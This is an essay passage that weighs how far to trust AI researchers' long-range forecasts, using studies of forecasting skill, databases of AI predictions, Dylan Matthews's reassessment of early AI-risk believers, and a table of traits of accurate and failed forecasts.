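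The result is harder to apply to AI builders, because a builder can work for years to make a method succeed, while an economist can't cause inflation by forecasting it. Average accuracy also matters less to someone funding research. A researcher who is right about one unpopular method in five may be well worth funding, since one success can cover the cost of four failures, but that researcher's next forecast will probably be wrong.

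Denrell also thinks that people who expected the Beatles to fail were probably being sensible, given what they knew. The same may be true of many who gave up on neural networks in the 1990s.

People usually check forecasts after something dramatic has happened, by asking who saw it coming. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that this can discredit even the most skilful forecasts. Checking this way also rewards people who predict something dramatic every year, because nobody checks in the quiet years. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what people predicted and then counting the outcomes. For AI, that would mean collecting every forecast that a method would transform the field within ten years, instead of starting from ChatGPT and looking for people who predicted it.

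### What collections of AI forecasts can show

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines a database of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012. The database includes 95 timelines, 62 from experts and 33 from non-experts. Human-level AI was expected in 16 to 25 years by 34 per cent of the experts and 39 per cent of the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had no detectable benefit.

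Only 12 of 55 predictions of when AI would arrive fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which is evidence against the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

The finding about experts is weaker than it sounds because it compares how far ahead people looked, not how close they came. Armstrong and Sotala accept that experts could still have been more accurate. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every forecast in the database whose date had passed had failed, and none of the others could yet be proved right. Armstrong had also reduced each forecast to a single date, usually the midpoint if someone gave a range, so a cautious forecast with a wide range looked the same as a confident one.

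Muehlhauser objects that such a sample is narrow. He found that about 70 per cent of the 65 individual forecasts in a related collection came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made 5, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s made 18, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 made 23. The people who assembled the original collection worked with a research institute that one of those futurists had co-founded, so they probably found the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. A search among machine learning researchers might have produced a quite different set.

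By 2018 the research project AI Impacts had counted about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). That count mixes individual statements with surveys, so it isn't directly comparable with the 95, but it suggests how much a small collection can miss. Muehlhauser's objection means that the database offers little evidence about whether builders forecast well or badly.

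### When intuition deserves trust

Without a usable record of results, one can ask whether a forecaster had any way of becoming good at the task. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied people, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions quickly. Despite this difference, they agreed in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that an expert's intuition is worth trusting only if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had a real chance to learn its regularities.

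A fire commander meets both conditions, because buildings usually give some sign before they collapse, and commanders see many fires and soon learn whether their judgements were right. A person forecasting political events decades ahead meets neither condition.

AI builders get enough feedback to develop good judgment on some questions but not on others. Someone who has trained hundreds of networks gets feedback within hours or days and may develop a reliable sense of which ones will train well. The same person can make only about four ten-year forecasts, one after another, in a forty-year career. Skill at the first task doesn't guarantee skill at the second, and Kahneman and Klein warn that people are poor at noticing where their own skill ends. Hinton knew how networks learned to classify images, but he had no comparable experience of how hospitals decide whom to hire.

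Armstrong and Sotala compared AI timelines with a list of conditions under which experts do well, and found that only one clearly applied: people expect some errors. They also distinguished progress by "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well, but nobody can say when someone will have a new idea, especially without knowing what the idea is.

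This distinction helps explain the mixed record since 2020. Reducing a language model's loss with more compute is mostly grind, and the forecasts of it were good. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives a related reason for optimism, that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable. But a forecaster still has to show that grind is enough to reach human-level AI, and people disagreed about that.

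Some people are better at forecasting than others, and organisers can identify them by scoring enough questions. The Good Judgment Project won a tournament on world events run by an American intelligence research agency, and *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) lists recruiting and keeping better forecasters as one of four things that made the project more accurate. Slate Star Codex puts the average intelligence of these superforecasters at only about the 80th percentile. AI researchers are seldom selected this way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) notes that its respondents had no known talent for forecasting, though the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate.

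### The case for trusting those who took AI seriously early

The best argument on the other side comes from the journalist Dylan Matthews, a former sceptic. In 2015 he went to a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. He was dismayed that people there discussed the dangers of future AI more than global poverty, and he criticised them in Vox. In his 2026 essay *The AI people have been right a lot*, he says he was obviously wrong.

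In 2015 he was doubtful partly because mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers did not seem worried. He now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it. By contrast, several people he met at the conference bet their careers on AI becoming important. Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell shaped the personality of its model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research.

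Matthews also reports that at the end of 2024 Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford predicted the AI developments of 2025 very accurately, though they underestimated revenue. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, a figure many people thought absurdly high. Matthews puts the actual figure on course for $650 billion to $700 billion, which would make the projection 20 to 26 per cent too low.

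Part of this argument holds despite the selection problem. Matthews had already described the group in print in 2015, as a critic, which is much better than starting from a success in 2026 and tracing it back.

The case differs for individuals. Matthews writes of the people he met that "I don't remember all of them," and those he names have become prominent. He also says that Askell and Shlegeris were not yet working on AI safety full-time. In addition, people who join a community because they share a belief have together made one bet, however many they are. With the example's numbers, that one success would raise the probability of skill to 25 per cent, not near certainty.

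It is also unclear which bets belong to the community's record. Matthews names the Extropians, a group of futurists, as a case where the same kind of speculation went badly wrong. But Muehlhauser notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky was active on an Extropian mailing list before he co-founded an institute devoted to AI risk. Counting the Extropians as the community's forerunners makes its record worse.

The bet was also modest. According to Matthews, these people shared an openness to the idea that AI could be hugely important and would probably improve quickly. They were right, but that idea is much less specific than a date for human-level AI. The danger that worried many of them most, a takeover by AI, has not happened and may never happen.

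The forecasts for 2025 are a better test because they had deadlines. But the larger survey of 2025 forecasts showed that accuracy over one year is weak evidence of accuracy over longer periods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that someone can be well calibrated on short, precise questions and poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. Cotra's record includes both good short-term forecasts and a poor long-term one, her 2020 model, which badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

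If the good short-term forecasts multiply the odds of long-range skill by 1.5 instead of 3, the probability rises from 25 to 33 per cent. Matthews now listens to forecasts he used to dismiss, and this increase is enough to justify that. He still thinks economic growth of 30 per cent a year is not the most likely outcome. He also works for a foundation that has long funded work on AI risk, which gives him some reason to think well of this community. However, few people in that position would have published his original criticism.

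### Traits of the accurate forecasts

If past success is weak evidence, perhaps the forecasts themselves had features a listener could have noticed at the time. The table compares six possible features.

| Trait | Forecasts that held, at least in part | Forecasts that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the bottleneck | Li (too few varied images); Sutskever in 2024 (too little new text) | Moravec in 1976 (computing power); LeCun in 2022 (facts missing from text) |
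| Having a measured curve | Kaplan and colleagues on GPT-3's loss; Moravec in 1988 on hardware | Moravec in 1976 on the price of computing |
| Testing cheaply at small scale | Kaplan and colleagues on loss; LeCun on handwritten digits | Simon and Newell (the Logic Theorist); Kaplan and colleagues on how to divide compute |
| Staking resources | Li on ImageNet; Hinton and LeCun on neural networks | Simon and Newell on symbolic AI |
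| Leaving the date open | Li; LeCun on deep networks | Bar-Hillel on translation; Minsky and Papert on networks with many layers |
| Revising in public | Sutskever on pretraining | Good on thinking machines; Hinton on radiologists |

Every trait of the successful forecasts also appears among the failures. Small tests look more useful when they measure what is being forecast. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of small models and forecast the loss of a larger one, while Simon and Newell tested a program on logic and forecast success in chess, music and psychology. But a close match doesn't guarantee a correct forecast, because Kaplan's mistaken advice on dividing compute also came from measured losses.

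Staking a career on a method is good evidence of sincerity, but not necessarily of foresight. Simon and Newell were as sincere as Hinton. A builder's work can also help the method succeed, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from foresight and how much from effort.

When a forecast has no deadline, a delay can't prove wrong someone who predicted success, as LeCun did with deep networks, but a later success can still prove wrong those who predicted failure, as Bar-Hillel, Minsky and Papert did.

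Philip Tetlock's work on political experts gives some support to revising forecasts in public. Gardner recounts in *Clear confident and wrong* that the experts who more readily admitted mistakes and adjusted their conclusions did better, and that the more famous experts were less accurate. Yet I. J. Good revised his predicted date several times and was wrong every time. Changing a date improves a forecast only if the forecaster has learned something about the obstacles.

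Anyone who studies old forecasts for such traits also risks finding patterns that aren't there. Suppose that six of twelve forecasts held and six failed, and that a coin toss decides which ones have a useless trait. The trait has a 7 per cent chance of matching the results in at least nine of the twelve cases. If someone tries thirty such traits, the chance that at least one fits that well is about 90 per cent. The idea that a test should measure the same thing as the forecast came from looking at these cases, so a fair check needs other forecasts, preferably ones that have not yet come due.
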